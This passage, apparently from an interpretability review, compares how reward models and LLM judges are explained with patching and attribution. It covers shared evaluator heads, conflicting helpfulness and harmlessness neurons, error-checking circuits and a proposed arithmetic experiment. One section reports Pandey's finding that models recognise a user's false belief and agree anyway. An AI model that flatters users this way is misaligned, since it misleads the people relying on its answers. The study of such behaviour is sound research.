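| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is a separate module in every model they studied except Gemma-3-12B. In that model, removing the three shared heads lowered accuracy on clinical questions to 63 percent, while removing three random heads had no effect.

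The random control makes the evaluator look more separate than it may be. Removing random components from the two smallest models reduced their accuracy to chance, which is 25 percent with four options per question. The random sets could include very early MLP sublayers, on which the rest of the model depends. In Qwen2.5-14B, the results of the three random draws had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which suggests that one draw ruined the model and the others did little harm. A fairer control would choose random components from the same layers as the evaluator. Removing the evaluator from Qwen2.5-7B also reduced its accuracy on algebra from 56 percent to the chance level of 25 percent.

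The researchers next tested whether the shared components carry the evaluation from one format to another. They recorded these components' activations while a model gave a 5-star rating, then inserted them into a run in which it would otherwise have answered "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive category in at least 99 percent of cases on four tasks, and in 66 percent on reviews. In the other four models, it did so more than half the time in only 2 of 19 model-task combinations.

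Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the formatters. On entailment, for example, they found that the formatter spread its support across all three labels. This can't be the whole explanation, since the transfer also never worked on Gemma-3-27B's grammar judgements, which have two labels. The researchers also raise the possibility that the shared components represent the evaluation differently in each format, but they consider this less likely because moving the activations along a single direction still changed the output in models where inserting the whole pattern failed.

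The evidence for a common evaluator is therefore strong in one model and suggestive in the others. Separating the evaluation from its translation into a token is still useful for explaining judges, because an explanation of the chosen token mixes the two. The boy-in-the-lake example might not involve an inconsistent evaluation. If Gemma says "Yes" only when it would give at least 4 out of 5, then a rating of 3 agrees with the answer "No", and the explanation needs to account for the pass mark instead.

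It may also be possible to bypass the formatter. The researchers read a score directly from one direction in the shared components, without training on human labels. On a small set of chatbot preferences, this score beat the prompted answer in four of the five models. For 1-to-5-star reviews, the expected rating worked better, probably because the rating scale already matched the human one.

A reward model resembles the shared evaluator with a linear head attached. It has no formatter to confuse the explanation, so it should be easier to explain than a judge in that respect. Finding out how the evaluation arises is equally hard for both.

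### Objectives that work against each other

Components of a scoring function can work against each other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained on both objectives often did worse than those trained on one. The neurons Tanwar and Atanasova identified for each objective causally promoted it and often suppressed the other. A substantial share of the neurons served both objectives, and these had a disproportionate influence on the models' behaviour.

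This is evidence that researchers can find causally important parts of a reward model. It also shows a risk in averaging patching effects over different kinds of pairs. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to the better answer's lead when helpfulness decides the comparison, and subtracts 1 point when harmlessness does. Its average effect over equal numbers of both kinds of pairs is zero, although it affects every comparison. Averaging the sizes of the effects would reveal the neuron's importance but hide that its effect changes direction. Reporting the effects separately for each objective is safer.

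Opposing contributions can also be a problem in decision-makers, so they don't distinguish scorers either. In GPT-2's circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, some heads make the correct name less likely.

### Producing an answer and checking it

A single language model can both produce answers and check them, so researchers can compare the two tasks within one network. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for simple arithmetic in four small models. They found that the models detect errors mainly with "consistency heads", attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. These heads are in the middle layers, but the models compute the result mostly in higher layers. A model can therefore calculate the right result and still miss an error in the solution it is checking, because the calculation finishes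 too late to help the check.

An explanation of how such a model calculates would not explain how it checks, or vice versa. This matters for anyone who hopes to learn about a chatbot by studying a reward model built from the same base, because even within one network, evaluation may use a different and more superficial process.

Checking a claim and agreeing with one seem to share more components. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the attention heads that respond when a user states a false belief and for those that distinguish true from false statements. In each of twelve models, 40 to 87 percent of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with wrong users from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed (69 to 70 percent).

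Pandey concludes that the models recognise the user's error and agree anyway. The silencing result supports part of this, since it shows that the heads help the model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong. If the heads also detected errors, silencing them should have made the model worse at judging statements, but it did not. The heads may pass on a signal that other components compute, or the model may have a second way of judging isolated statements.

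The two studies don't contradict each other. Both of Pandey's tasks give the model a finished claim, while the arithmetic study compares checking a result with working one out.

### What the circuits of decision-makers add

Pandey's work also bears on whether attribution predicts patching in decision-makers. The ranking of heads uses the size of the change in what each head writes,

‖W_O(v̄₊ − v̄₋)‖,

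where v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the head's average value vectors under the two conditions and W_O is its output matrix. Pandey reports that patching the heads one at a time reproduced this ranking in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The two methods measure different things, so this result isn't directly comparable to the correlation of 0.31 for judges, though it sounds much better. Pandey describes the measure as a form of direct attribution, but its formula contains no readout direction. It counts everything a head writes, including information that only later components use. It can therefore rank the early component in the toy example highly, while direct attribution would give that component a score of 0. The agreement supports the measure, but it doesn't show that direct attribution works better on decision-makers than on reward models.

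At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads were sufficient but no longer necessary. Patching their clean activations into a corrupted run restored the original behaviour, but replacing their outputs with averages didn't remove it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. Nadaf's explanation may therefore hold for some components of large networks, but this redundancy is in a model that chooses tokens.

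Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, skipped attribution and ranked heads by patching. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". For each head, they replaced its activation with the one from the same prompt without the cue, and counted how many wrong answers changed back to the right one. They then patched the eight highest-ranked heads together on new questions. In three models, this undid 69 to 92 percent of the changes that four kinds of cue had caused, compared with at most 8 percent for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

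Gupta and colleagues use interventions to show convincingly which heads matter, but they leave open how those heads work together. They call some heads "readers", because these attend to the letter in the cue, and others "writers". But attention to that letter may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. In the one model where they tested the path between the two groups, the writers also passed on the effects of random heads.

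Decision-makers have some well-tested circuits, found with methods that don't rely on direct attribution. Comparing these successes with Nadaf's negative result doesn't show that scorers are harder to explain, because the studies differ in method, in how well the paired texts match, and in the number of examples.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison would use the same base model, the same change to the text and the same intervention for both kinds of network. Arithmetic makes this possible. Let x be "3 + 4 =" and x′ be "3 + 5 =". Train one copy of the model to give the answer, and another, with a scalar head, to score answers to the same questions. Then measure

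decision-maker: M(x) = f₇(x) − f₈(x),
scorer: M(x) = r(x, 7) − r(x, 8),

where f₇ and f₈ are the logits for the two answers. Both quantities should be positive for x and negative for x′. The prompts differ in one token, so all positions line up. The scorer's measure compares two answers to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels. This would not be true if we simply compared the score of "7" after the two prompts.

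The experimenter would replace each component's output on x with its output on x′ and record the change in M. For the scorer, this means patching the runs on both answers. Direct attribution should predict the direct part of each change almost exactly, which checks the code. The main result would be how well direct attribution and a gradient method such as edge attribution predict the total change. Repeating this on hundreds of sums, with several training runs and model sizes, would show how much the results vary.

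Training a third copy to answer "right" or "wrong" about a proposed result would separate the effect of the output type from the effect of the task. Its measure would be the "right" logit minus the "wrong" logit for the answer 7, minus the same difference for the answer 8. If attribution predicted patching results less accurately in the scalar scorer than in this judge, training with a scalar head would be the likely cause. If it predicted them less accurately in both than in the model that produces answers, checking answers would be harder to explain than producing them, whatever the output type. Equal accuracy in all three would mean that the failures reported so far come from the methods and the test pairs.
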